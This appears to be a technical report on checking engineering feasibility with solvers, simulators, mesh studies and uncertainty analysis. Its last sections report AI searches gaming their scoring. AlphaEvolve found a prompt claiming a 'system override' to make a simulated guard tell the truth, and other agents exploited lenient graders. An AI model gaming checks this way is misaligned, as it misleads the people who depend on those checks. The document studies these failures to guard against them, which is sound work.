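- **Land.** If solar farms average 10 watts per square metre over the year, they need about 2,300 square kilometres to supply 23 gigawatts.
- **Minerals and materials.** If the sorbent lasts 10,000 cycles, the plants wear out 2.3 kilograms per tonne of gas, or 2.3 million tonnes of sorbent a year. Methods that use crushed rock once need roughly a billion tonnes of rock or more, and Taylor and colleagues give world iron ore production as just over 3 billion tonnes.
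- **Labour.** If a plant that captures 500,000 tonnes a year takes 3,500 worker-years to build, the 2,000 plants in the plan need 700,000 builders for ten years.
- **Time.** The largest plant in operation can remove 36,000 tonnes a year, according to E&E News' *World’s largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*. Reaching a billion tonnes in ten years means doubling that capacity about every eight months.

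The same article describes Stratos, a plant in Texas designed for 500,000 tonnes a year. Construction began in May 2023, and the opening has slipped from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. The plan needs 2,000 plants of that size and should explain how they would be built faster, although one delayed project does not prove that later ones will be slow.

Resource checks can refute a plan that needs more of a resource than will exist by its deadline. They seldom refute the technology itself, because supplies grow and people can substitute one material for another. Public budgets and accounting identities constrain government programmes in a similar way.

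### Hard limits, records and present practice

Under the stated conditions, no plant can use less than the minimum of 121 kWh. The range of 360 to 1,200 kWh only describes present practice. A checker who set the limit at 360 kWh would reject every large improvement on existing plants, although people usually ask a generator for improvements.

The gap can be much wider, for example if the plan's fallback is to grow plants and bury them. Storing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as sugar takes about 10.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, and a square metre of land receives about 6.3 × 10⁹ joules of sunlight a year at an average of 200 watts. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the smallest area that conservation of energy allows. The other two rows use efficiencies from Taylor and colleagues.

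| Kind of bound | Share of sunlight stored | Land for a billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 100% | 1,700 km² |
| Microalgae in controlled reactors | 3–6% | 30,000–60,000 km² |
| Typical crops | 0.25–0.5% | 350,000–700,000 km² |

A claim that 1,000 square kilometres would be enough is impossible. A claim of 20,000 would need an efficiency above 8%, well above what the reactors achieve, so the checker should ask for strong evidence, but conservation of energy does not rule it out. If the checker treated typical crops as the limit, they would reject any claim below 350,000 square kilometres, including the estimate of 250,000 that Taylor and colleagues cite for switchgrass, a fast-growing crop. The opposite mistake is to treat a record efficiency as proof that a whole project is feasible, since growing algae in a small reactor does not show that anyone can supply water to 30,000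 square kilometres of reactors.

Each constraint should therefore be labelled as a hard limit, a record or present practice. If a proposal goes beyond a record or present practice, that is a reason to ask how it would do better, but it does not refute the proposal. Hard limits also restrict forecasts. For example, the plan's energy use cannot halve even once from its starting point of 200 kWh.

### Checking constraints by machine

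A proposal may have to meet hundreds of constraints at once, and constraints that can each be met separately may be impossible to meet together. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. Engineers often use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle logical conditions combined with arithmetic.

Take the aluminium bracket for the pump, which may bend by at most 1 mm under 1,000 newtons and weigh at most 0.5 kilograms. Suppose its arm is a solid bar of length L = 200 mm and width w = 40 mm, and the solver has to find the thickness t. A closed-form test, meaning a formula that gives the answer directly, supplies the bending at the tip:

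bending = 4FL³ / (Ewt³),

where F is the load and E, about 69,000 MPa, is the stiffness of aluminium. To keep the bending below 1 mm, the arm must be at least 22.6 mm thick. To stay under half a kilogram, it can be at most 23.1 mm thick. The solver would report that the constraints are satisfiable and might offer 23 mm. With an arm of 210 mm, the limits become at least 23.8 mm and at most 22.0 mm, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and no thickness works. The proof covers only solid bars of this width, and a hollow or ribbed arm might still pass.

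A solver can also prove that a property holds over a whole range of values. *Emergent Formal Verification* (2026) explains how to do this with Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. The user asks Z3 for a case in which the property fails, and if no such case exists, the property holds. Suppose the bracket may be 40 to 60 mm wide and needs at least 8 mm of metal on each side of a central 26 mm cable hole. Z3 can return 40 mm, which leaves only 7 mm on each side. If the smallest allowed width is 42 mm, no width in the range breaks the rule. Sometimes Z3 cannot decide and returns "unknown", which should never count as a pass.

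The proof covers only the formulas, so a mistranslated constraint would give a valid proof about the wrong problem. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), a language model writes the formulas by turning a written problem into Z3 code, which then computes the plan. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) counts a model-written checker for text rules as formally correct only if another solver proves it equivalent to a reference. Few engineering proposals come with such a reference, so a person has to compare the formulas with the requirements.

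Once the formulas are right, a solver applies them in the same way on every attempt. *EngiAgent* (2026), a system of language models for engineering problems, uses a language model to judge whether the code matches the problem, but instructs this judge to be more lenient after repeated failures.

### CADEngBench: designs that compile and then fail

Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench* (2026), combined solvers and closed-form tests in a benchmark for computer-aided design (CAD). Its 40 tasks come from 12 areas of engineering. In each, a model writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for building solid shapes, and the program faces four levels of checks:

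1. It must run and produce a valid solid.
2. The shape must match the one required.
3. The part must stay correct when someone changes its dimensions. The benchmark tests this by varying the parameters and by checking constraints with Z3.
4. The part must pass closed-form physics tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the five models, with 22 of its 40 designs passing overall. CADCoder, a model specialised in CAD, passed the first level on 39 tasks but the third on only two, and one of its designs passed overall. Singh and Dubey find that current systems fail mainly at the third level. With the least detailed prompts, one attempt in 60 passed, compared with 20 in 60 with the most detailed prompts they report. Repeated attempts helped the leading commercial models but not CADCoder.

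*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), a larger benchmark with the same name, tested eight models on 300 parts and used a stress simulation instead of the closed-form physics. One generated part failed at the third level because a parameter meant to set the radius of a flange also moved the bolt holes and the base of a cone. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part. A check at a single size could have missed this error.

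Across all eight models, 1,030 of 2,400 programs produced a valid solid, and 58.1% of those 1,030 broke at least one stated requirement. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

Some of those requirements were general manufacturing rules: walls at least 1.0 mm thick, holes at least 2.0 mm wide, and no hole deeper than eight times its diameter. Singh and colleagues describe them as screens and do not claim that they determine whether a workshop can make the part. Manufacturers routinely use sheet metal thinner than 1 mm and drill much deeper holes with special tools. Used as hard limits, these rules would reject parts already in production.

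## Choosing a simulator and judging whether its run can be believed

A checker can use arithmetic to show that a bracket is too heavy, but needs a simulator to find the peak stress at a rounded corner next to a bolt hole. People use the word "simulator" for four different things, and the same result is much stronger evidence from some of them than from others.

| Kind of simulator | Cost | Main errors | Evidence that can support a result |
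|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver | Seconds to days per run | Coarse mesh, wrong inputs, unsuitable equations | Exact solutions, mesh refinement, measurements |
| Surrogate model | Many solver runs in advance, then a fraction of a second | Those of the solver plus its own | Solver runs that it was not trained on |
| Learned world model | Expensive training, then often close to real time | Objects that vanish, shapes that drift, impossible collisions | Recordings of real outcomes |
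| Language model imagining the outcome | Minutes of text generation | Unknown for any single case | Its record on earlier forecasts |

### From solving equations to imagining the result

A *numerical solver* computes the outcome from equations that people already trust. For the bracket, it divides the metal into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations of elasticity for all of them at once. Run times vary widely even among small problems. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) solved a two-dimensional supersonic flow over a step in 102 seconds. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) simulated crystal grains growing in copper, in runs that took from 8 minutes to more than 6 hours on one core of a laptop. A solver's great advantage is that a checker can examine each source of error separately.

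A surrogate model gives up some of that in return for speed. Suppose a solver gives peak stresses of 265, 184 and 135 MPa for bracket arms that are 20, 24 and 28 mm thick. A parabola through those three points is a simple surrogate. At 22 mm it predicts 220 MPa and the solver gives 219, so it works well between the training points. At 14 mm it predicts 446 MPa and the solver gives 540, so it understates the stress by 17%. Real surrogates have many more inputs, which makes it harder to see when a design lies outside the range of their training data. The checker should therefore compare the surrogate with fresh solver runs near the proposed design, and run the solver on the final design itself. These checks matter more when a generator searches for designs that the surrogate rates highly, because the search also finds designs that the surrogate rates highly by mistake.

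A *learned world model* is trained on recordings to predict what happens next, often as video, without anyone writing down the equations. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 papers from 2018 to June 2026 and compares these models with conventional simulators. The models' images can be convincing. In a study of one that imitates the game Doom, only 58–60% of people could tell its images from the real game. But such models learn how scenes usually look and are not guaranteed to obey physical laws. For example, objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different results at different times.

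A more basic problem for feasibility checks is that world models rarely output the quantity in the acceptance criterion. Of the 163 papers that presented a model, Wang and colleagues found only 6 that let users query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. A video of a loaded bracket contains no stress value to compare with 195 MPa. They also found little evidence on how much results vary between repeated runs. Their counts measure what researchers have worked on rather than how accurate the models are. Some recent designs combine a learned model with a conventional physics engine. World models may still suit proposals where appearance matters, such as a robot controller that works from camera images.

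The option that takes the least work is to ask a language model what would happen. Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, has a step called "simulation review", in which the model steps through a proposed mechanism or experiment and looks for ways it could fail. The model solves no equations, so the result is a forecast in words. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory support for several of the system's hypotheses, including drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells. Those experiments tested selected outputs of the whole system, so they don't measure how often simulation review is wrong. Such a review can suggest what to check, but it can't show that the stress in a bracket stays below 195 MPa.

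An AI agent can also write a new numerical solver. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested this on 168 tasks from 61 computer graphics papers, covering fluids, cloth, rods, and rigid and elastic bodies. The agents received the geometry, physical parameters and rendering code, and had 30 minutes to write the code that computes the motion. A vision-language model judged the video, and a separate program checked whether the motion obeyed physical laws such as conservation of mass. The agents did not know which laws the program would check.

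| Agent's model | Average score out of 100 | Solvers with valid output | Solvers with 60 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 79% | 37% |

The other five models scored below 30. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the videos, although Jiang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts. They call the 60-point mark preliminary. The scores are based on how the motion looks and whether it obeys some physical laws, not on measurements of real cloth or water, so even a perfect score would not validate a solver for engineering. Where an established solver exists, it is usually safer to let the AI system write only the input for it.

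### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verifying the program starts with a problem whose answer is known. For the solid 200 mm arm from the constraint-solver example, the bending formula gives a deflection of 0.95 mm at a thickness of 23 mm. A good solver should give about 1% more, because the formula leaves out a small deformation called shear. In *AI CFD Scientist*, Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a viscosity model that an AI agent had written for unusual fluids. With one exponent set to 1, the model describes an ordinary fluid, whose exact speed in the middle of a channel is known. The computed speed was within 0.5% of that value.

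Another method is to put a known number into the simulation and try to recover it from the results. Manna and colleagues set the activation energy, which controls how strongly grain growth depends on temperature, to 0.230 electronvolts. From a small set of runs at four temperatures, with 15 grains each, they recovered 0.296, which is almost 30% too high. From 1,000 runs, after correcting for the limited size of the simulated samples, they recovered 0.228. The close match is evidence that the whole chain from input file to analysis works, but it does not validate the model, because the target was their own input, not a measurement.

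Validating the bracket simulation requires a test on a real bracket. A technician could glue strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches, to a similar part and load it with 1,000 newtons. Suppose the solver predicts 120 MPa at one gauge and the measured strain corresponds to 126 MPa. If the measurement is accurate to within 2%, the solver's prediction is too low at that point. If it is accurate only to within 10%, the two figures are compatible and the test has shown little. Agreement would support the solver's predictions only for similar shapes, loads and temperatures.

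The third kind of evidence is an estimate of how far off the answer could be, given the mesh, the uncertain inputs and the differences found in validation. Without such an estimate, a computed stress of 190 MPa gives no good reason to believe that the real stress is below 195 MPa.

Two standards deal with how much of this evidence is enough. NASA first issued NASA-STD-7009, its standard for models and simulations, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It rates credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to changes. No pass mark applies to every project, so the people responsible for the decision set the levels they need. Anyone who presents results to them must include an estimate of the uncertainty or state clearly that they have no estimate.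 They must also warn of violated assumptions, unmet acceptance criteria and any use outside the model's limits.

ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published the V&V 40 standard in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A team first states the question and the "context of use", meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and by how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the team's work must be on 13 credibility factors, which range from software quality to how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. Under NASA's standard, the same two considerations determine how critical a simulation is.

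Suppose the workshop will load every finished bracket to 1,500 newtons before anyone installs it. The simulation then mainly saves the cost of failed prototypes, and a mesh check plus a hand calculation may be enough. If the bracket will hold a pump above a walkway and nobody will test it, the decision depends entirely on the simulation, and a mistake could injure someone. The checker should then ask for strain measurements on similar brackets and for a second person to review the inputs, even if the computed stress is the same as in the first case.

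### A mesh check on the bracket

Suppose the bracket has an arm 23 mm thick that meets the wall plate at a rounded inner corner, where the stress is highest. The checker runs the stress analysis three times, halving the edge length of the blocks between runs. Each halving multiplies the number of blocks by eight, because the model is three-dimensional.

| Mesh | Number of blocks | Peak stress | Result against 195 MPa |
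|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 20,000 | 168 MPa | Pass |
| Medium | 160,000 | 192 MPa | Pass |
| Fine | 1,280,000 | 198 MPa | Fail |

The stress rises by 24 MPa at the first refinement and by 6 MPa at the second. The ratio of these changes gives the observed order of accuracy,

p = ln(24/6) / ln 2 = 2,

which means that the error falls with the square of the block size. If the pattern continues, further refinements would add 1.5 MPa, then about 0.4, and so on, and the sum of all these additions is 6/(2² − 1) = 2 MPa. The estimate for an infinitely fine mesh is therefore

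198 + 2 = 200 MPa.

Engineers call this Richardson extrapolation. The bracket fails, although it passed in the two coarser runs. The coarse mesh's result was 16% too low and the medium mesh's was 4% too low, and neither error would have been detectable from its run alone.

The extrapolated value is also an estimate, so engineers often multiply the estimated error by a safety factor of 1.25 and report a range, using a measure called the grid convergence index. Here the range is 198 ± 2.5 MPa, and even its lower end, 195.5 MPa, is above the limit.

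The calculation works only if the results converge as the mesh gets finer. If the drawing shows a perfectly sharp inner corner, the stress there is infinite in elasticity theory, so the computed peak keeps rising, for example from 168 to 210 to 262 MPa. The changes grow with each refinement, and there is no limit to extrapolate to. Modelling the radius that the workshop will actually cut fixes this. More generally, an observed order of convergence far from the method's theoretical order is a reason to look for a fault or refine the mesh further.

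A small change in a result between two meshes can also be misleading if the meshes are almost the same. The system of Somasekharan and colleagues refines its mesh by about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere, and calls for closer study only when a result changes by more than 5%. Making every block of the coarse bracket mesh 10% finer would reduce the error from 32 to about 26 MPa and raise the peak stress from 168 to about 174 MPa. That is a change of 3.3%, so the coarse mesh would pass despite its error of 16%. In a paper it wrote, the system cited a largest change of 2.47% as confirmation that the mesh was fine enough. If the error in that flow also falls with the square of the cell size, an error of more than 10% could remain.

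The limit on the acceptable change has to be set before the runs, like any other acceptance criterion. In one session with the system of Oza and colleagues, the task was to check whether the result for a flow at three times the speed of sound depended on the mesh. The language model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells, both runs passed their numerical checks, and the model proposed accepting the result. A fixed program blocked this because nobody had set a limit on how much the two runs could differ, and the session ended as inconclusive.

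### Simulations that an AI system sets up

AI agents can now handle a whole simulation, from writing the input files and building the mesh to starting the solver and interpreting the output. Some of their mistakes stop the solver and are easy to notice, but others let the run finish normally with wrong results. In the paper written by AI CFD Scientist, two runs that should have used different settings gave results identical to a third in every digit, because the new settings never reached the solver. The system excluded those two runs, and simply comparing the output files is enough to find this particular fault.

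Three groups have tested ways of catching such silent failures, each on its own system.

| System and developers | How it judges a finished run | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI CFD Scientist, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | A vision-language model inspects images of the flow | 16 planted faults and 4 clean runs | Flagged 14 faults and all 4 clean runs |
| CFD Forge, Carnegie Mellon University | Fixed numerical checks for each type of flow | 36 replayed states, of which 18 had planted faults | Accepted none of the faults |
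| AutoMOOSE, University of Illinois Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory | Tests against physical laws and known growth rates | 25 simulation tasks | 19 runs completed, 15 judged credible |

Somasekharan and colleagues took four finished simulations that had already passed (a jet, a step, a series of hills and a channel) and planted four kinds of fault in each: deleted required output, data replaced with zeros, a stated target that the flow could not reach, and a run cut short. A check of whether the solver had finished could miss all of these. The vision-language model, GPT-5.5, flagged all 12 faults of the first three kinds and two of the four shortened runs. In the two it missed, the planned end time had been changed to match the shortened run, so the images looked complete.

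The model flagged 14 of the 16 faulty runs, but it also flagged all four clean ones, so the only two runs it approved were faulty. Rejecting every run would have caught all 16 faulty ones. Somasekharan and colleagues explain that the clean runs came with a request for output that the test did not show to the model, which does not happen in normal use. In their earlier studies, the check flagged 7 of 21 runs that had passed the solver-level checks, so it does not reject everything. But the 20-run experiment gives no usable estimate of how often it rejects good runs. For the shortened runs, they recommend running a fixed test of whether the flow has stopped changing, before showing the model any images.

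Oza and colleagues rely on such fixed tests throughout. A language model prepares the simulation and proposes what to do next, but it does not decide whether a result is acceptable. For flow through a nozzle, one check compares the mass that enters with the mass that leaves. After one simulated millisecond the difference was 1.35%, against a limit of 0.1%, and the flow was still changing. The agent continued the run to six milliseconds, the difference fell to 0.055%, and the run passed. In a simulation of air flowing past a cube, the solver finished and the average drag had settled, but the swings in the sideways force were still growing. They had increased by a factor of 2.1, above the limit of 1.25. The researchers set that limit after seeing the data, so this case illustrates the check but does not test it.

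To find out what the checks contribute, they gave recorded states to one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In one set-up, the model was given the measured quantities but not the check results. Of the 18 planted faults, 13 were visible in what it received, and it accepted 12 of those 13 faulty runs in all three repeats, including one whose record showed that the solver had not completed. With the check results, it accepted no faulty run. The instructions also differed between the two set-ups, so the check results may not explain the whole difference, and a larger model might do better without them. A simple rule that used the check results and no language model also accepted no faulty run, so the language model added nothing to this part of the work.

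Fixed checks can be wrong too. One searched the solver's log for signs of a fatal error, matched a harmless line that the solver prints at start-up, and stopped a healthy run. In the replay, every set-up rejected that run when it received the false alarm. Both faulty checks that the researchers replayed led to false rejections rather than false passes, but two cases are too few to expect this in general.

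Manna and colleagues test simulation results against what the physics requires. When grains in a metal grow, large ones absorb small ones, so the total number of grains must not increase. When an iron-chromium alloy separates into two phases, the total amount of chromium must stay constant. In the one alloy simulation they report, it drifted by about 6 parts per million, within their limit of 10. Both constraints are sound, though any numerical method needs a small tolerance.

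The benchmark's 25 tasks concerned grain growth and relied largely on a weaker test. In theory, one divided by the number of grains rises in a straight line over time, and the system requires a fit of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect line. All 25 input files were valid and 19 runs completed, but the system rejected four of the 19 for falling slightly short of 0.90, though those four may well have been correct. In a separate comparison, simulations set up by hand with 15 grains each reached only 0.75 and 0.80 at two of the temperatures, because with so few grains the count falls in large steps and fits a line poorly. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the system catches silent failures, and the 0.90 threshold may also lead it to reject correct runs.

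A simulation with a wrong input can still pass many of these tests. If an agent loads the bracket with 100 newtons instead of 1,000, every computed stress is a tenth of what it should be, but the mesh still converges and the forces still balance. The checker can catch this by adding up the forces at the bolts and comparing the total with the 1,000 newtons in the written requirement. The material, supports and units are also worth checking against the requirement.

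### Uncertain inputs

Even inputs that match the requirement are usually estimates. Suppose the designer increases the radius of the bracket's inner corner, and a new mesh study gives a peak stress of 180 MPa under a 1,000-newton load. In a single run, the design passes with 15 MPa to spare. But the pump's load varies with its speed and the amount of water in the pipes, and manufactured arms vary in thickness.

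Assume that the load has an average of 1,000 newtons and a standard deviation of 5%, so that it stays within 5% of the average about two-thirds of the time. Stress is proportional to load, so this alone gives the stress a standard deviation of 5%. The thickness has a standard deviation of 1.5%. Bending stress falls with the square of the thickness, which adds about 3%. If the two vary independently, they combine to

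√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8%, or 10.5 MPa.

The limit of 195 MPa is 15 MPa, or 1.43 standard deviations, above the average stress. If the stress is normally distributed, it has about a 92% chance of staying below the limit. That figure depends strongly on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of staying below 195 MPa |
|---|---|
| Load varies by 5%, thickness by 1.5% | 92% |
| Load varies by 10%, thickness by 1.5% | 79% |
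| As in the first row, but real stresses are 5% higher than computed | 71% |

The last row uses the difference from the strain-gauge example. A steady 5% simulator error matters more here than doubling the variation of the load, which is one reason to validate the simulator before working on probabilities.

Few proposals are simple enough for a formula like this. The usual alternative is the Monte Carlo method, in which the checker draws random values for all uncertain inputs, runs the simulator, repeats this many times and counts the passes. If the true chance of passing is 92%, 100 runs will typically estimate it to within about 5 percentage points and 1,000 runs to within about 2. At an hour per run, 1,000 runs take six weeks on one machine, so people often use a surrogate model for this step. Rare failures need even more runs. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the failure rate could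 still be as high as about 0.3%. Inputs that rise and fall together also have to vary together in the draws, or the result can be far too optimistic.

The acceptance criterion then needs a required probability as well as a limit. If the owner wants 99%, the average stress in this bracket can be at most about 172 MPa, so the 180 MPa design fails. The owner should also decide what the existing safety factor of 1.4 is for. If it was meant to cover variation in the load, requiring 99% on top of it counts the same uncertainty twice and may reject a good bracket.

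Sometimes the owner knows only the range of an input, such as a load between 900 and 1,150 newtons, and has no evidence that it follows a bell curve. The checker can then report the range of results, here 162 to 207 MPa, and the load at which the verdict changes. The bracket meets the limit up to 1,083 newtons, so the next step is to measure whether the pump's load ever exceeds that.

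## When a proposal is revised until it passes

After the bracket failed in simulation, its designer enlarged the radius of the inner corner and ran the simulation again. An AI system can repeat these steps hundreds of times without human help. In this *repair loop*, the generator uses the simulator's result to revise the design, and the simulator tests it again, until the design meets the acceptance criterion or the budget runs out. The loop works better when the result includes details as well as "fail". For example, "200 MPa at the inner corner, limit 195" shows where the metal is overloaded and by how much.

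Repair loops can greatly raise pass rates, as o3's results on EngDesign showed. But each round also gives a bad design another chance to pass by mistake, so a pass on the 100th attempt is weaker evidence of feasibility than a pass on the first.

### What the loop gains

In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) built a repair loop for 3D printing. Their software reshapes the surface of an existing object, such as a pen holder, in 200 small steps to match a style described in words, such as "brick". To see how much this weakens objects, they first applied six styles to each of 30 popular models without any simulation in the loop. They then simulated dropping each of the 180 resulting objects from 1.5 metres onto a hard surface. An object counted as sound if the stress stayed below 45.6 MPa, the level at which the plastic starts to deform permanently. All 30 originals were sound,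 but only about 26% of the restyled objects were.

With the loop switched on, the software simulates the half-finished object from time to time and holds back further changes where the stress is high. One version multiplies each movement of the surface by 1 − r, where r is the local stress divided by a critical value. A second version uses

e^(−r/(1−r)),

which is stricter. At 80% of the critical stress, the first version still allows 20% of the movement and the second only about 2%. A third version freezes any point where the stress reaches the highest value found in the original object.

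A simulation took 4.6 minutes on average and a styling step 2.7 seconds, so simulating after every step would have taken 15.5 hours per object. Faruqi and colleagues therefore tried four schedules for running the simulator. Under the best one, it ran only when the surface had moved a certain distance relative to the local thickness, and it ran after less movement where the stress was already high.

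Between 80.2% and 100% of the objects were sound in each of the twelve combinations of version and schedule, with three combinations reaching 100%. The measured match to the requested style did not decline significantly. However, the same kind of simulated drop test guided the loop and graded the finished objects, so a score of 100% shows that the loop reliably meets its own criterion, but not how many printed objects would survive a real fall. Faruqi and colleagues also point out that the simulation omits the printing method and its settings, and that a drop does not represent every kind of use.

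In that system the simulator guides the generator. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, go further and give a fixed program the last word. Mímir decides once a day how much to irrigate a field. A language model proposes an amount, and a simple soil model computes how much water the soil will hold the next day:

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − evaporation − drainage.

Evaporation here includes the water that plants take up. The language model may revise its proposal for up to three rounds. The fixed program then simulates a range of amounts around the final proposal, as well as no irrigation and a complete refill. It picks the amount that breaks the fewest limits, using the lowest cost to break ties, and removes any water beyond what the soil can hold. Mímir also keeps notes on past mistakes for the language model to use, but these notes cannot change the soil model,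 the limits or the scoring.

In the paper's illustrative example, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water, plants wilt at 10.5 mm, 3.8 mm will evaporate by the next day and no rain is due. The language model first proposes 8 mm of irrigation, then 4 mm, then none, because the soil will still hold 15.9 mm the next day without it. Not watering is sensible for one day, but at the same evaporation rate the soil would reach the wilting point in less than two and a half days, which is beyond the simulator's 24-hour horizon. Mímir can still water the field the next day, but a repair loop that used the same simulator to make a single decision for the whole week could not.

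Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. Their score combines water used, dryness, runoff and drainage, and lower is better. They ran the comparisons on different stretches of data, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Part removed | Cost with the part | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by the language model | 109.1 | 180.5 |
| Final limits on the amount | 147.2 | 259.9 |
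| Simulator | 149.5 | 730.5 |

Without the simulator, irrigation fell from 3.29 to 0.45 mm, which suggests that the system let the soil dry out because it had no information about the later effects of too little water. The scores come from replaying past weather and soil records, not from a field trial, and the paper does not give the weights of the four parts of the cost. It also describes a version in which the fixed program searches without a language model but reports no score for it, so it is unclear how much the language model adds.

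### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a generator submits n bracket designs. Design i has a true peak stress q_i, and the simulator returns

y_i = q_i + e_i,

where the errors e_i are independent, follow a bell curve, average zero and have standard deviation s. Anyone who picks the design with the lowest y_i tends to pick one whose error happened to be favourable. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse*: even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is on average too good.

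If all the designs are equally good, the errors alone decide which one wins. The probability that a single error is less than z standard deviations in the favourable direction is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that this holds for all n errors is Φ(z)ⁿ, and setting it to one half gives the winner's median lead. For 100 designs,

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.9931, so z ≈ 2.46.

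The average lead is slightly larger, at about 2.5 standard deviations, because a few winners are exceptionally lucky.

Suppose every design has a true stress of 215 MPa, above the limit of 195 MPa, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 10 MPa.

| Designs tried | Winner's average lead | Winner's simulated stress | Chance that at least one design passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 215 MPa | 2% |
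| 10 | 1.5 s | 200 MPa | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 s | 190 MPa | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 s | 183 MPa | almost 100% |

Every pass in the last column is a false pass. Rerunning the simulation does not help, because most simulators return the same error for the same design.

Usually some designs really are better than others. Let the true stresses vary around their average with standard deviation t. The simulated stresses then vary by √(s² + t²), and the share of a design's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

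t² / (s² + t²).

If true quality varies as much as the error, this fraction is one half. Suppose the designs have an average true stress of 205 MPa and both s and t are 10 MPa. The best of 100 designs will have an estimated stress about 2.5 × 14.1 ≈ 35 MPa below the average, or roughly 170 MPa, but its expected true stress is about 187 MPa. The selected bracket is better than average, but its expected margin below the limit is about 8 MPa instead of the apparent 25 MPa, and it still has roughly a 14% chance of exceeding the limit.

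Real loops differ from this calculation in two ways, with opposite effects. Revisions of one design resemble each other and share much of their error, so 100 revisions may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. But instead of drawing designs at random, the generator keeps the changes that lowered the simulated stress, even when only the error fell and the real stress did not.

The errors may also have a much longer tail than a bell curve. Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers a fault that makes the calculated stress close to zero. A random batch of 1,000 designs has a 63% chance of including at least one such design, which would then get the best score by a wide margin. A search guided by the scores may find the fault much sooner.

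### Searches that found the fault

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes a search program that had to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, without putting too much force on them. In some designs, the computed force was too large for the computer to store and registered as zero. These designs received perfect scores, although they would have destroyed the aircraft.

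*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) continues that collection with 26 cases from more recent AI research, 16 of them previously undocumented. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to appear successful. Dharna and colleagues argue that modern large models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. Such collections show what can happen but not how often, because researchers remember and submit the striking cases.

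Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, met the problem while working with AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. One weakness arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program tested it only at separate points. As a simple illustration, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the test looks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

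f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes.

Other weaknesses came from limited precision. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance. A search can come close by crowding corners together. If four points in a row are 0.001 apart and about 1 away from a corner, their distances from it differ by only about one part in a million. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which removes the reward for crowding. Another problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The usual formula for the distance between two axes divides by the sine of the angle between them, so rounding errors can dominate when the cylinders are almost parallel. The researchers accepted only contacts inside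 a cube 100 units wide.

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a puzzle in a simulator where cheap language models played three guards. The guards stand in front of three doors, with prizes of 0, 100 and 110 dollars. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve soon found two questions that logically guarantee the 110 dollars, but they earned only 83 dollars on average because the models could not follow the complicated wording. The simulator's score for a correct solution was therefore too low. The search then tried other wordings, and the one that earned the full 110 dollars announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. This strategy works only in the simulator, because the liar in the original puzzle would still lie.

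Sometimes the fault is in the information a candidate receives. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also used AlphaEvolve to find a formula that measures progress through a geometric procedure. The formula's input data accidentally included a count of the objects created so far. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found formulas that used this count as a clock instead of measuring the geometry.

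A search may find such a fault in very few rounds. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which an AI agent works for up to an hour on each proposal and can write its own search programs. The agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. An agent may run thousands of trials in its hour, so the number of rounds understates the amount of searching.

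Surrogate models can easily pass a bad design in this way. Suppose someone asks for the lightest bracket arm in an alloy whose allowable stress is 450 MPa. A search using the parabola fitted earlier will choose a thickness of about 14 mm, where the parabola predicts a stress within this limit but the solver gives 540 MPa. Minimizing weight moves the design outside the training range, to a thickness where the surrogate understates the stress.

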